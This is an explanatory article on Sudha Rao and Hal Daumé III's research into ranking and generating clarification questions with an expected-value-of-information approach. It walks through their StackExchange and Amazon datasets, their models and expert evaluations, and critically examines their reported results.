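# Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III on learning to ask good clarification questions

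## Valuing a question by its likely answer: the idea, the data and the 2017 pilot

A clarification question asks for information that a text leaves out. Such questions are common on technical help forums, where a reader often has to ask which version of a program someone is running before being able to help. Between 2017 and 2019, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III, her doctoral adviser at the University of Maryland, built systems that ask clarification questions. Their work in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, rests on the idea that a question is good when its likely answer would be useful.

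Rao was a fifth-year doctoral student in computer science when the work won a best long paper award at the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), according to *Daumé and Rao win Best Long Paper Award at ACL 2018* (2018), from the University of Maryland's computing institute, UMIACS. Daumé is a professor of computer science and language science. He also directs the university's institute for interdisciplinary work on artificial intelligence, according to his university profile page, *Hal Daumé III*.

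### What counts as a clarification question

Rao's (2018) dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Ask Useful Clarification Questions*, defines a clarification question as one about information that is missing from a given context and that someone needs to solve a task or make a decision. Most earlier question-writing programs produced reading-comprehension questions, like those on a standardised test, which are meant to be answered from the passage. A program can often make such a question by rearranging a sentence, for example by turning "John met Sally" into "Who met Sally?" This method can't produce clarification questions, because they are about information the text omits.

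Booking systems ask for missing information, but only for items their designers listed in advance. A program that sells flights, for example, keeps asking until it has a city of origin, a departure time and an airline. A technical forum has no such list. The missing item might be the operating system version, or whether the user has installed some library, so the program has to work out both what is missing and whether it matters.

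Rao also distinguishes missing information from words that are unclear or have several meanings. A telephone system that fails to catch a word may ask "The problem with what?", and the caller repeats something already said. Other programs ask which of several people or things a name refers to. Rao's systems are meant to ask about things the writer never mentioned. The distinction is less clear than her definition suggests, and her own opening example is a borderline case. A person tells a robot, "Please bring me my coffee mug from the kitchen." The kitchen holds several mugs, so the robot ought to ask what colour the mug is. The request doesn't mention the colour, but the robot needs it only because "my coffee mug" could refer to more than one object.

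The mug illustrates the broad claim that opens Rao and Daumé's prize-winning 2018 paper, *Learning to Ask Good Questions*: "machines cannot effectively collaborate with humans unless they can ask questions." In the accompanying talk, Rao and Daumé gave further examples. A search engine given the query "How long does it take to get a PhD?" should reply "In which field?", and a request for a lasagna recipe should prompt a question about dietary restrictions. Rao's explanation is that speakers leave out whatever they take to be shared knowledge, and that a person and a machine often share less than the person assumes. This claim motivates the research, but the experiments test only whether a program can pick or write a useful question about a text.

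### Terry, Parker and three possible questions

Rao and Daumé explain their idea through a post from Ask Ubuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The writer, whom they call Terry, is trying to install a small scientific program named ape. The configuration step stops with an error message. Terry has the library the program needs, but the installer does not find it. A reader, whom they call Parker, asks, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" Terry then edits the post to add "Ubuntu 14.04 LTS".

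Parker could have asked for the make of Terry's wifi card. Terry could easily have answered, but the answer would not have helped with the installation. Parker could also have asked whether Terry was running Ubuntu 14.10 with kernel 4.4.0-59-generic on an x86_64 architecture. That question is about the right part of the computer, but it names one exact configuration out of a great many, so Terry would almost certainly reply "No" or "I do not know", and Parker would learn very little. The version question is better because Terry can plausibly answer it and the answer is likely to help.

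*Are you asking the right questions?* (Rao, 2017) gave an earlier version of this example, with a sillier question about whether the moon was waxing or waning in place of the one about the wifi card. The wifi card question is a harder test because people do ask about wifi cards on computing forums, so a program that checked only whether a question suited the forum would accept it.

Rao and Daumé want the system to help while Terry is still writing, before Parker sees the post. It would show a short list of questions that later readers are likely to ask, and Terry could add the missing information at once. Rao cites a 2013 study that gave some reason to think this would help. In it, Muhammad Asaduzzaman and colleagues found that posts often wait a long time for an answer because they are not clear enough.

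### Expected value of perfect information, in two forms

To turn the comparison of Parker's three questions into a calculation, Rao and Daumé borrowed from decision theory. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) measures what it is worth to learn a fact before making a decision. In its classical form it is the difference between two averages:

EVPI = E[ max over d of u(d, x) ] − max over d of E[ u(d, x) ]

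Here x is the unknown fact, d is a decision, u(d, x) is how good that decision is if the fact is x, and E is the average over the possible values of x, weighted by probability. The left-hand term describes someone who chooses after learning x, and the right-hand term describes someone who has to choose without knowing it.

As an invented example, suppose Parker knows two repairs, one that works only on Ubuntu 14.04 and one that works only on other versions, and thinks there is a 60% chance that Terry has 14.04. Count a successful repair as 1 and a failed one as 0. Without asking, Parker's best choice is to recommend the repair for 14.04, which is worth 0.6 on average. If Parker knows the version, he always recommends the right repair, which is worth 1, so learning the version is worth 0.4. Learning the make of the wifi card is worth nothing, because no answer would change Parker's recommendation.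 The value can never be negative, because Parker is free to ignore the answer.

Decision analysts express this value in more than one way. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a recent paper in the field, distinguishes the increase in expected utility that information brings from the most a person should pay for it. A buyer can compare the second measure with the price.

Rao and Daumé use a simpler formula:

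EVPI(q | p) = sum over answers a of P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

In this version, p is the post, q is a possible question about it, and a runs over the possible answers. P(a | p, q) is the probability of getting answer a, and U(p + a) is the utility, scored from 0 to 1, of the post with that answer added. Neural networks trained on past forum exchanges estimate both quantities. The system computes the sum for each candidate question and ranks the questions by the result. Rao and Daumé describe this as modelling a choice that a human questioner makes by imagining how the other party would reply.

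The formula keeps the classical form's averaging over answers but leaves out the decision, because U rates a piece of text and nothing represents what Parker would do with it. The formula also doesn't subtract the utility of the unaltered post, U(p), but this doesn't affect the ranking because U(p) is the same for every question. It also omits the burden of asking, such as Terry's time or the annoyance of a pointless question. A system can use the score to rank questions, but not to tell whether the top one is worth asking. Other researchers later built systems that decide whether to ask.

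Parker's three questions show the difference. The numbers are again invented. Terry's post currently has a utility of 0.30. Terry has a 90% chance of giving a usable answer to the version question, which would raise the utility to 0.80. Otherwise it stays at 0.30. The wifi card question is just as easy to answer, but the answer raises the utility only to 0.32. The kernel question has a 2% chance of a "yes", which would be very informative and raise the utility to 0.90, and a 98% chance of a "no", which would rule out a single configuration and raise it to 0.35. The last column subtracts 0.10 for asking.

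| Question | Calculation | Score | Gain over 0.30 | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of Ubuntu | 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 | 0.750 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Make of wifi card | 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.30 | 0.318 | 0.018 | −0.082 |
| Exact kernel | 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.35 | 0.361 | 0.061 | −0.039 |

The version question scores highest by a wide margin, and it is the only one worth asking. Averaging over the possible answers changes which question comes first. The most valuable single answer in the table is a "yes" to the kernel question, so a system that considered only the best possible answer would ask that question instead. Without the version question among the options, the kernel question would rank first with a score of 0.361, and a system that always asked its top-ranked question would ask it even though it isn't worth asking.

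### Drawing 77,097 triples from forum histories

Rao and Daumé estimated P and U from many triples, each made up of a post, a clarification question that somebody asked about it, and the answer that the post's author gave. They took the triples from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that publishes its full history, including the time of every comment and edit. The collection could grow so large because nobody had to write or label the triples by hand.

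The procedure takes posts that their authors later edited and recovers the version from before the edit. The question is the first comment that contains a question mark, with any text after that mark removed. The answer is either the author's first edit after the question or the author's first comment after it. The edit counts only if it is longer than four words, a threshold meant to exclude corrections of spelling and style. If both exist, the procedure keeps the one closer in meaning to the question, which it measures by averaging numerical representations of the words in each text and comparing the averages.

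Rao and Daumé filtered out comments that are phrased as questions but serve another purpose. They dropped questions that begin with "have you", "did you try", "can you try" or "could you try", because a question like "Have you considered installing X?" is really a suggestion. In the dissertation, Rao also excludes questions longer than 20 words or symbols and those containing words such as "duplicate" or "downvote", which concern the running of the site.

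The result was 77,097 triples from three sites. Half come from superuser, a site for computer users in general, about a third from askubuntu, and the rest from unix, which covers Unix and Linux systems. Rao chose these sites because they were large enough to learn from, their questions tend to suit many different posts, and their subjects were close enough to combine. Between 35% and 40% of the posts had more than one clarification question. Rao kept only the first, since later ones may be part of an ongoing conversation.

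This method matters for the formula because a triple exists only where the author responded, so the data contain no unanswered questions. Such questions are common. Tavakoli, Zamani and colleagues, in *Analysing Clarification in Asynchronous Information-Seeking Conversations*, studied three other StackExchange sites, on quantitative finance, English usage, and science fiction and fantasy. They found that between 85% and 90% of comments that looked like clarification questions went unanswered. The true share is probably lower, because they counted only replies posted as comments, and because many of the comments they checked by hand were jokes, suggestions or off-topic remarks. Even so, a model trained only on answered questions cannot learn how often people do not reply, which in the worked example is the 10% chance that Terry gives no usable answer.

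### Checking the data

Rao and Daumé ran three checks, first reported in the supplement to their 2018 paper and repeated in Rao's dissertation. The most basic tested whether the extracted questions were clarification questions. Three crowd workers judged each of 1,000 sampled questions. They marked 91% as asking for more information, 7% as offering an answer or a suggestion, and 2% as neither. Rao and Daumé then removed the openings typical of suggestions, so the final data should be somewhat cleaner than the sample. Some noise remained, and they give the example "do you mind making that an answer?" As they describe the task, the workers judged each question without seeing its post. The 91% is therefore good evidence that the questions request information, but weaker evidence that the posts lacked that information.

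In a smaller check, Rao and Daumé read 100 clarification questions and found 13 that called for a yes or no. So people on these forums mostly ask open questions, which fits the preference for "What version?" over "Are you running exactly this version?"

In the remaining check, Rao and Daumé tested whether clarification questions help. They took posts that had gone a week without an answer and compared those that had a clarification question with those that didn't. The figures are the share of each group that eventually got an answer.

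| Site | With a clarification question | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| askubuntu | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| unix | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| superuser | 0.45 | 0.34 |

The difference is in the same direction on all three sites and is large on superuser. Rao and Daumé present it as a sign that clarification questions are useful, but this correlation could arise even if the questions had no effect. Posts on popular subjects or about solvable problems will attract more readers who think them worth a response, and so more questions and more answers. There could also be a bias in the other direction, since the vaguest posts presumably draw the most questions and are the hardest to answer. Measuring the effect itself would require choosing at random which posts receive a question.

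Tavakoli and colleagues report a related result that has the same problem. On the three sites they studied, a post was more likely to get an accepted answer when its author had replied to clarification questions. But an author has to return to the site to accept an answer, and authors who return to reply are the most likely to do that too.

### The 2017 pilot

Rao first tested the idea on a smaller scale, in the paper she presented at the ACL student workshop in 2017. She had about 37,000 triples from the same three sites, with answers taken only from edits. For each post, she used Lucene, search software that matches texts by the words they share, to find similar posts in the data. The model then had to pick the question someone had actually asked about the post from a list of ten, where the other nine had been asked about the similar posts.

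Rao also ran an easier version in which the nine other questions came from posts chosen at random. She tested two simpler methods as well. One was a classifier that uses only which words and short word sequences occur. The other was a plain neural network that receives the same post, question and answer as the EVPI model but does not split the problem into a probability and a utility. The table gives the share of askubuntu posts for which each method chose the original question.

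| Method | Others from similar posts | Others chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Word sequences | 11.6% | 54.9% |
| Plain neural network | 17.4% | 49.0% |
| EVPI model | 23.3% | 61.1% |

When the other nine questions are random, most of them are about something else, and matching words finds the original more than half the time. When they come from similar posts, word matching does little better than chance. The EVPI model does best in both settings, and its lead of about six percentage points over the plain network in the harder one is the first evidence that reasoning about answers helps. Rao gives no margin of error for that lead. In the harder setting, the model still misses the original question more than three times out of four, although it places it among its top three choices 51% of the time.

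Rao then gave the harder task to 14 graduate students in computer science, using 50 examples. They chose the original question 36% of the time, and 42% on the examples where they felt fairly confident. Most knew something about Unix or Ubuntu but were not experts, and Rao attributes their difficulty mainly to the background knowledge the posts require. The scoring may also explain part of it, because questions taken from similar posts are often sensible, and a student who chose one of those instead of the original got no credit. Rao raised the same doubt about the model's errors, and named evaluation as one of the main things to improve, since there is no single right question for a post.

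## The 2018 ranking model and what its test showed

The pilot did not show whether the EVPI model's wrong choices were poor questions or just not the ones somebody had asked. For the 2018 paper, Rao and Daumé doubled the data, revised the model and paid experts to judge the candidate questions.

### From a post to a ranked list

The model reuses old questions instead of writing new ones. As in the pilot, Lucene finds the ten most similar posts, giving more weight to shared words that are rare. The questions about those posts become the candidate questions, and the replies become the candidate answers.

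The model then converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Rao and Daumé gave each word a vector of 200 numbers, computed from 3 billion words of StackExchange text so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text one word at a time and carries information forward, combines the post's word vectors into a single vector. Two more LSTMs do the same for questions and answers.

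Next comes the answer model. It takes the vectors for the post and one candidate question and predicts what the answer should look like, as another vector. It then weights each candidate answer:

P(a_j | p, q_i) = exp(−dist(F(p, q_i), a_j)) × sim(q_i, q_j)

F(p, q_i) is the predicted answer, a_j is a candidate answer, and q_j is the question it originally answered. sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, and dist is 1 minus sim. An answer therefore gets a large weight if it is close to the prediction and originally answered a similar question. When the candidate question is "What version of Ubuntu do you have?", the answer "Ubuntu 11.10" should get a large weight even though it came from someone else's post.

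The utility model scores the post with each candidate answer added. In theory it needs only the post and the answer, but Rao and Daumé found that the rankings improved when it also received the question that prompted the answer. Following the EVPI formula, the ranking model then multiplies each answer's utility by its weight, adds up the results over the ten answers for each question, and ranks the questions by their totals.

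The totals are only loosely expected values, because the weights don't have to sum to 1 as probabilities do. In the pilot, Rao divided the weights by their total so that they would. The 2018 formula omits this step, so a question that resembles several other candidates gets more total weight. In this invented example with three candidate answers, the two Ubuntu answers each have a utility of 0.6 and "from source" has a utility of 0.8.

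| Question | Weight of "14.04" | Weight of "11.10" | Weight of "from source" | Total | Total divided by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What version of Ubuntu do you have? | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| How are you installing ape? | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The version question has the higher total, even though the installation question has the higher true average. There is some evidence of this in the published rankings. In one example from Rao's dissertation, about a faulty USB drive, the top question has a score of 1.01, which is too high to be an average of utilities between 0 and 1.

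### Training the two networks

Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The answer model's loss is:

loss_ans = dist(F(p_i, q_i), a_i) + sum over j of dist(F(p_i, q_i), a_j) × sim(q_i, q_j)

Here q_i is the original question and a_i is the author's answer to it. The part before the sum pulls the prediction towards that answer. The sum also pulls it towards the answers to other candidate questions, more strongly for questions that are more similar to the original. Rao and Daumé added the sum because people can ask for a version number in many ways, and "Ubuntu 12.0" is as valid a reply as "Ubuntu 14.04 LTS".

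The utility model learns from one positive and nine negative examples per post. The positive example, labelled 1, pairs the post with its original question and answer. The negative examples, labelled 0, pair it with the questions and answers from the nine similar posts. In the illustration from Rao and Daumé's talk, the question "What OS are you using?" with the answer "Ubuntu 11.10" gets a 0, and so does the question about the wifi card. The operating system question would have been sensible to ask, and Rao and Daumé acknowledge that their labels are noisy in this way. The labels also train the network to recognise which question and answer belong to a post, which is not quite the same as recognising which answer would be useful.

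The paper prints the utility loss as y log u, where y is the label and u is the predicted utility. Standard binary cross-entropy, the loss that Rao and Daumé name in the text, is:

−[ y log u + (1 − y) log(1 − u) ]

The printed version lacks the minus sign and the half that deals with negative examples. Taken literally, it would push the utility of real answers towards 0 and ignore the nine negatives. This is evidently a misprint, because *ranking clarification questions*, the code Rao and Daumé released with the paper, uses the full function.

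Training minimises the sum of the two losses, adjusting the three LSTMs and the two networks built on top of them together.

### Ten experts and 500 posts

To test the model, Rao and Daumé drew 500 posts from data they had kept out of training: 250 from superuser, 160 from askubuntu and 90 from unix. They hired ten people with experience of administering Unix systems through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Each of the five pairs of experts judged 100 posts. For every post, an expert saw the ten candidate questions in random order, chose the best one, and marked as valid any others that would be reasonable to ask. The best question automatically counted as valid. The experts rated 17% of their judgements as educated guesses.

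Rao and Daumé measured agreement within the pairs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.15 for the best question and 0.58 for whether a question was valid. It rose to 0.87 when Rao and Daumé counted a pair as agreeing if one expert considered the other's best question valid, so the experts rarely thought each other's choices unreasonable.

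Rao and Daumé report that both experts accepted more than two candidate questions for about 85% of posts, and more than three for half. They probably should have written "at least two" and "at least three", because the score for random guessing implies an average of only 2.6 such questions per post. Either way, most posts had several good candidates, so a model that misses the original question may still have chosen a good one, which settles the doubt about the pilot.

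The experts rarely agreed on a single best question, so Rao and Daumé gave a model credit for choosing either expert's best, which they call the union of the "best" marks. For validity they used the intersection, so a question counted only if both experts had marked it valid. This prevents one lenient expert from making most of the list count as correct.

### Scores with the original question included

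Rao and Daumé compared the EVPI model with several alternatives. One was a classifier that uses sequences of up to three words. They adapted another, the community question-answering baseline, from the winning entry in a 2017 contest to rank comments on a forum for residents of Qatar. It uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to compare the post and the question by their spelling, word vectors and topics. They also tested three plain neural networks. The closest comparison is the network that receives the post, the question and the answer, because it has the same inputs as the EVPI model and about as many adjustable parameters.

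The table gives precision at 1 (p@1), the percentage of posts for which the question ranked first is a correct one.

| Method | "Best" for either expert | "Valid" for both experts | Original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 17.5 | 26.4 | 10.0 |
| Word sequences | 19.4 | 25.6 | 10.7 |
| Community question-answering | 23.1 | 33.6 | 18.5 |
| Network with post and question | 21.9 | 31.6 | 15.4 |
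| Network with post and answer | 24.1 | 32.3 | 18.8 |
| Network with post, question and answer | 25.2 | 34.4 | 20.5 |
| EVPI | 27.7 | 36.1 | 21.4 |

The EVPI model comes first in every column. In their talk, Rao and Daumé describe its p@1 lead over all the baselines as statistically significant at the 5% level. But its lead over the network with the same inputs is only 2.5 percentage points on the "best" measure, or about a dozen of the 500 posts. When Rao and Daumé scored the top three questions instead of the first, that lead shrank to 0.7 points (23.4 against 22.7) and was no longer significant.

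All the scores are also low in absolute terms. The EVPI model's first choice was a question that both experts accepted just over a third of the time. Rao presents the figures as a starting point for a new task.

### Taking the original question out

These results have a serious limitation because the test posts are themselves in the collection that Lucene searches. The most similar post it finds is always the test post itself, so the original question and the author's real answer are always among the candidates. A system helping Terry with a new post would have neither, because nobody would have asked the question yet.

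The original question is also a very good candidate. At least one expert chose it as the best for 72% of posts, so always picking it would score 72 on the "best" measure, far above the EVPI model's 27.7. The model ranked the original question first for 21.4% of posts. If experts chose it as the best at the same 72% rate on those posts, it accounts for about 15 of the model's 27.7 points.

Rao and Daumé call the usual test "overly optimistic" for this reason and also report results without the original question. The full figures are in a supplement. Besides p@1, they report mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when a method ranks all the correct questions near the top of the list.

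| Method, original question excluded | p@1, "best" | MAP, "best" | MAP, "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 17.4 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| Word sequences | 16.3 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| Community question-answering | 22.6 | 29.3 | 38.5 |
| Network with post and question | 20.6 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| Network with post and answer | 22.6 | 28.9 | 37.9 |
| Network with post, question and answer | 22.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
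| EVPI | 23.7 | 29.1 | 39.6 |

The EVPI model's advantage mostly disappears. On p@1, it leads the network with the same inputs by 1.5 points and the community question-answering baseline by 1.1. Rao reports in her dissertation that, excluding random guessing and word sequences, the methods showed no statistically significant differences.

The paper's main text gives a more favourable account, reporting that the neural models beat the non-neural baselines and that only the differences among the neural models are insignificant. The first claim holds for the word-sequence baseline but not for the community question-answering baseline, which is also non-neural. That baseline has a higher p@1 than two of the three plain networks and the highest MAP of all on the "best" measure. Rao repeats the sentence in the dissertation, next to the table that contradicts it.

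Another problem in the p@1 column is that the score for random guessing barely changes when the original question is removed, though it should fall sharply. With the original included, an average of 1.75 of the ten candidates counted as best. The original accounts for 0.72 of these, which leaves about one best question among nine. Random guessing should therefore score about 11, but the table gives 17.4.

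The evaluation script that Rao and Daumé released may explain this. To compute p@1 without the original question, it deletes whichever question the model ranked first and checks the one ranked second, so the original stays in unless the model ranked it first. If the published figures came from this script, as the score for random guessing suggests, the p@1 column measures how good each method's second choice was. The script does remove the original question when it computes MAP, so the MAP columns are better evidence. On MAP, the EVPI model is slightly behind the community question-answering baseline for "best" questions and slightly ahead of every other method for "valid" ones.

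### Evidence for using answers and for the formula

Rao and Daumé conclude that answers help a model find good questions and that the EVPI formula is a good way to use those answers, but these two conclusions need separate support.

Among the plain networks, adding the answer to the post and question raises p@1 for "best" from 21.9 to 25.2, and a network that receives the answers without the questions still scores 24.1. Answers are therefore useful in this test, but one of them is the post author's real reply to the original question. Because that reply was written about the same post, it may mention the same program or hardware, and a network could use such matches to find the original question. When the original question is excluded, the networks that use answers do slightly better on MAP for "best" and slightly worse on MAP for "valid" than the network that uses only the post and question.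 The test therefore doesn't show that answers borrowed from other posts help choose a question for a new post.

The EVPI model's 2.5-point lead over the network with the same inputs is the relevant result for judging the formula. Rao and Daumé attribute this lead to how the model considers alternative questions and answers. They did not test the model with single parts removed, such as the answer loss or the sum over answers, so the experiment can't show which part produced the gain.

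The released code raises a further doubt, because it scores a question mainly by its utility with its own answer, as the plain network does. It adds a small amount for other candidate answers, but only if the questions that drew them have almost the same average word vector as the question being scored. The answer loss has no effect on training, because it compares averages of fixed word vectors and never uses the predicted answer. This may not be the exact code behind the published results, since it has two and three hidden layers where the paper describes five. If the experiments used something close to it, the EVPI model's lead is little evidence of the value of imagining the possible answers and averaging over them.

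### Generic questions at the top

Rao also looked at individual rankings. In one post, a Linux machine has run out of memory and frozen. The writer has tried the SysRq keys, a keyboard shortcut for sending emergency commands to Linux, without success, and wants a safe way to restart the machine without cutting the power. These are five of the candidate questions with the model's scores. The first is in its original wording and the others are paraphrases:

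| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | "why would you need this?" |
| 0.77 | Does the print screen key work only together with the fn key? |
| 0.59 | Does the writer have administrator (sudo) rights? |
| 0.55 | Has the writer checked that the SysRq keys are switched on? |
| 0.49 | Is the machine a laptop or a desktop? |

The top-ranked question could follow almost any request for help, and this post already gives the reason for the request. Rao thinks it probably ranked first because it is generic, while the question the expert preferred was too specific for the model to find. From this and two other examples, she concludes that the model is good at predicting generic questions but not at predicting very specific ones.

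How the candidates were collected probably contributes to this. Every candidate except the original was written for another post, so a specific question is likely to mention something the new post doesn't involve, while a generic one still fits. The formula was meant to penalise overly specific questions, like the one about Terry's exact kernel, but it has no comparable safeguard against overly vague ones if the utility model scores their answers highly.

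Three examples are not much evidence for a general tendency, and one ranking from Rao and Daumé's talk suggests the opposite. It is for a post by someone who has no wifi after restarting Ubuntu but gets it back by shutting the computer down and booting it again. In the question the model ranked first, a commenter disputes that the two procedures differ and asks, "are you really rebooting?" This question is very specific, but it fits the post so closely that it is almost certainly the one originally asked there, and the model would not have had that question for a new post.

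## From ranking questions to writing them, 2018 to 2021

A system that picks from old questions can't produce a new one. In her dissertation, Rao gives the example of a ranking model whose data cover only Ubuntu. The data may contain "What version of Ubuntu are you using?" many times, but the model can't produce "What version of Windows are you using?" Ranking also depends on Lucene finding good candidates. Rao and Daumé therefore turned to models that write questions from scratch.

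### Why imitation produces bland questions

The obvious tool was a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that reads one text and writes another, word by word. It chooses each word of the question using the text it has read and the words it has already written. Training makes the questions that people really asked as probable as possible, by minimising this loss:

L = − sum over t of log p(q_t | q_1, ..., q_(t−1), c)

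Here c is the context, meaning the post or product description, and q_t is word number t of the human question.

Rao and Daumé (2019), in *Answer-based Adversarial Training for Generating Clarification Questions*, report that a model trained this way on Amazon product pages writes very generic questions, such as "What are the dimensions?" In an invented example, 5% of the questions about every product ask for its dimensions, and the other 95% are split evenly among fifty questions that fit only that product, so each specific question has a share of about 2%. A model that learned these shares perfectly would still ask for every product's dimensions, because it outputs the most probable question it can find. Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *Diverse and Specific Clarification Question Generation with Keywords*, add that a generic question may be highly probable under this kind of training without being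 relevant.

### Using a hypothetical answer as a reward

To fix this, Rao and Daumé returned to the idea behind the ranking model and rewarded a question for its likely answer. They used the StackExchange triples and a new set from Amazon's Home & Kitchen category. In an Amazon triple, the context is a product's title and description, the question comes from a shopper, and the answer comes from the seller or another customer. For example, a shopper asks about a set of non-stick pans, "Are they induction compatible?" and is told no, because they are aluminium. The Amazon set has 19,119 product descriptions for training and 2,305 for testing, with an average of seven questions each.

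Rao and Daumé first trained three models separately. The question generator learned by imitation, as above. The answer generator, another sequence-to-sequence model, learned to write an answer given a context and a question. The utility model learned to tell a context's real question and answer from a pair drawn at random. The random pairs make this task easier than the 2018 one, and word matching alone did well on such a task in the pilot. A high score from this utility model may therefore mean little more than that the question suits the product.

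In the next stage, the question generator writes a question, the answer generator writes a hypothetical answer to it, and the utility model scores the context, question and answer together to produce the reward. A single answer replaces the sum over possible answers in the EVPI formula. This probably wouldn't matter for Terry's post, since the most likely answer to the version question is also a valuable one. But a question that usually gets an uninformative answer and occasionally a decisive one would score too low.

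Ordinary training can't use this reward directly. It works by calculating how a tiny change in each of the network's numbers would change the loss, and the utility model scores finished words, which don't change by tiny amounts. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trying out questions and making the better ones more probable. The loss is:

L = −( r(sampled question) − r(baseline question) ) × sum over t of log p(q_t | q_1, ..., q_(t−1), c)

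Here r is the reward, and the baseline question is the one the generator produces by choosing the most probable word at every step. If the baseline question's reward is 0.6, training makes the sampled question's words more probable when its reward is 0.8 and less probable when its reward is 0.4.

Learning from rewards alone is slow when a model starts out writing random words, so Rao and Daumé used MIXER, an existing method that mixes imitation with reinforcement learning. At first, the model learns the whole question by imitation. With each pass through the data, it learns two more words from the reward instead, starting from the end of the question. Rao and Daumé found that using the reward for the whole question didn't work, so the model always learns the first two words by imitation.

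### Training the scorer against the writer

The utility model had learned only from questions written by people, which made it a weak guide to the quality of machine-written ones. Rao and Daumé therefore continued to train it alongside the question generator, teaching it to give high scores to human questions and low scores to generated ones. The two models then form a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one model produces outputs and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The full system, GAN-Utility, has this objective:

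max over U, min over M of E[ log U(c, q, A(c, q)) ] + E[ log(1 − U(c, M(c), A(c, M(c)))) ]

U is the utility model, M is the question generator, A is the answer generator, and q is a human question. U is trained to increase the whole expression, and M is trained to decrease it.

The answer generator is used in both halves, so even a human question is paired with a machine-written answer, although the data contain a human one. Rao and Daumé found that real answers made U too strong. It could recognise the human examples by their answers, and the question generator would have lost reward because of text it didn't produce. The answer generator also stays frozen throughout this stage. Rao and Daumé leave training it to future work, but freezing it has a clear advantage, because the system can then raise its reward only by asking different questions, not by writing more convincing answers to the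 same ones.

Zhang and Zhu object that the generated answers may be unreliable, because the information is by definition missing from the text. The answer generator can only guess, for example, whether a particular pan works on an induction hob. But a plausible guess may be enough for judging a question, since a person deciding what to ask doesn't know the answer either. A more serious problem is that adversarial training changes U's score into an estimate of whether a person wrote the question, and U isn't trained on any data about whether an answer helped a buyer.

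### Ratings for 300 products

Rao and Daumé tested the system on 300 Home & Kitchen products, with five crowd workers judging each question. For specificity, workers gave a 4 to a question that fits more or less only this product and a 1 to a question that fits anything in the category. They also rated usefulness to a potential buyer or current user from 0 to 4, but agreed less on these ratings, so Rao and Daumé reduced them to two values. A question gets a 1 if it would help a large number of buyers or belongs in the product description, and a 0 otherwise.

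| Source of the question | Useful (0 to 1) | Specific (0 to 4) | Asks for new information (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (GAN-Utility) | 0.96 | 3.52 | 0.87 |
| Reward only, no adversarial training | 0.91 | 3.29 | 0.88 |
| Imitation only | 0.91 | 3.05 | 0.85 |
| Retrieval with Lucene | 0.68 | 2.87 | 0.95 |
| Human question | 0.72 | 3.38 | 0.93 |

The full model beat the other three methods on usefulness and specificity by statistically significant margins. For a shower curtain with a cats-and-dogs design, the imitation model generated "is it waterproof?" and the full model generated "is this shower curtain mildew resistant?"

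The human questions scored low on usefulness because shoppers ask for their own purposes, while the workers rated usefulness to buyers in general. One shopper, for example, asked how long a duvet cover would take to reach their postcode, which matters to hardly anyone else. The retrieved questions have the same weakness because people wrote them too.

This result makes the full model's lead harder to explain. Adversarial training rewards a model for writing questions that resemble human ones, but the workers found human questions much less useful than those the imitation model already wrote. Closer resemblance could explain the gain in specificity, since human questions scored higher than the imitation model's on that measure, but not the gain in usefulness.

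The reward-only model is the closest test of the idea carried over from 2018. Rewarding questions for the utility of their likely answers made them more specific than imitation did, but no more useful. The further gain came with adversarial training, but Rao and Daumé did not test an adversarial version that ignores answers, so it is unclear whether the hypothetical answers contributed. They also did not compare writing questions with ranking them, since the retrieval method picks at random from the questions asked about ten similar products and does not use the EVPI model.

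The usefulness figures also don't fit the scale the paper describes. A question that asks for nothing new should get a 0 for usefulness, so the full model, which scored 0.87 for new information, could hardly score 0.96 for usefulness. In her dissertation, Rao treats such questions as "not applicable" and doesn't mention converting them to 0, so the averages probably leave them out. If so, at most about 84% of all the full model's questions were useful, against 77% for imitation and 67% for people, which leaves the order unchanged.

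The workers saw only a product description and a question. Nobody answered the generated questions, so the test couldn't measure whether an answer would have helped anyone. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* and *Asking What Matters*, both from 2026, tie the reward more closely to a result. The rewards they describe depend on whether a reply brings a model closer to the correct answer and on how much the missing information affects a software task.

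### Automatic scores and failures

The automatic scores are mixed. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a generated question shares with the human questions about the same text, and METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms. Diversity is the proportion of unique three-word sequences in a system's output.

| Method | Amazon BLEU | Amazon METEOR | Amazon diversity | StackExchange BLEU | StackExchange METEOR | StackExchange diversity |
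|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.20 | 12.82 | 0.130 | 4.26 | 8.99 | 0.226 |
| Reward only | 16.77 | 12.69 | 0.121 | 3.89 | 8.79 | 0.251 |
| Imitation only | 17.02 | 12.72 | 0.106 | 3.49 | 8.49 | 0.218 |

On Amazon, the imitation model has the best BLEU score of the three models and the full model has the worst. Rao and Daumé explain that each product has up to ten human reference questions, and at least one is likely to be generic, so a generic output will often match. If so, BLEU gives higher scores to the kind of question they were trying to avoid. The diversity figures suggest that they only partly succeeded, because human questions still score higher, at 0.69 on Amazon and 0.75 on StackExchange.

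Rao and Daumé used only automatic scores for StackExchange, because they considered the posts too technical for crowd workers and did not hire experts as they had in 2018. In some of their examples, the full model's question is clearly better than the imitation model's. For a post about Ubuntu no longer starting after an update, the imitation model generated a question about the amount of memory, while the full model generated "what happens when you try to boot into safe mode?"

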